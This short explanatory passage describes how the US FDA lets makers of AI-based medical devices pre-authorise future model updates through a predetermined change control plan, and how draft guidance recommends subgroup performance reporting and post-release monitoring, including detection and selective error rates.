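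The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices submit a "predetermined change control plan", which describes future updates to an AI model and how the maker will test them. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release those updates without a new application. Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 also recommends reporting performance for subgroups of patients and planning how to monitor performance after release. If a device gives warnings, its maker could include the detection rate and selective error rate in both the change control plan and the monitoring plan.
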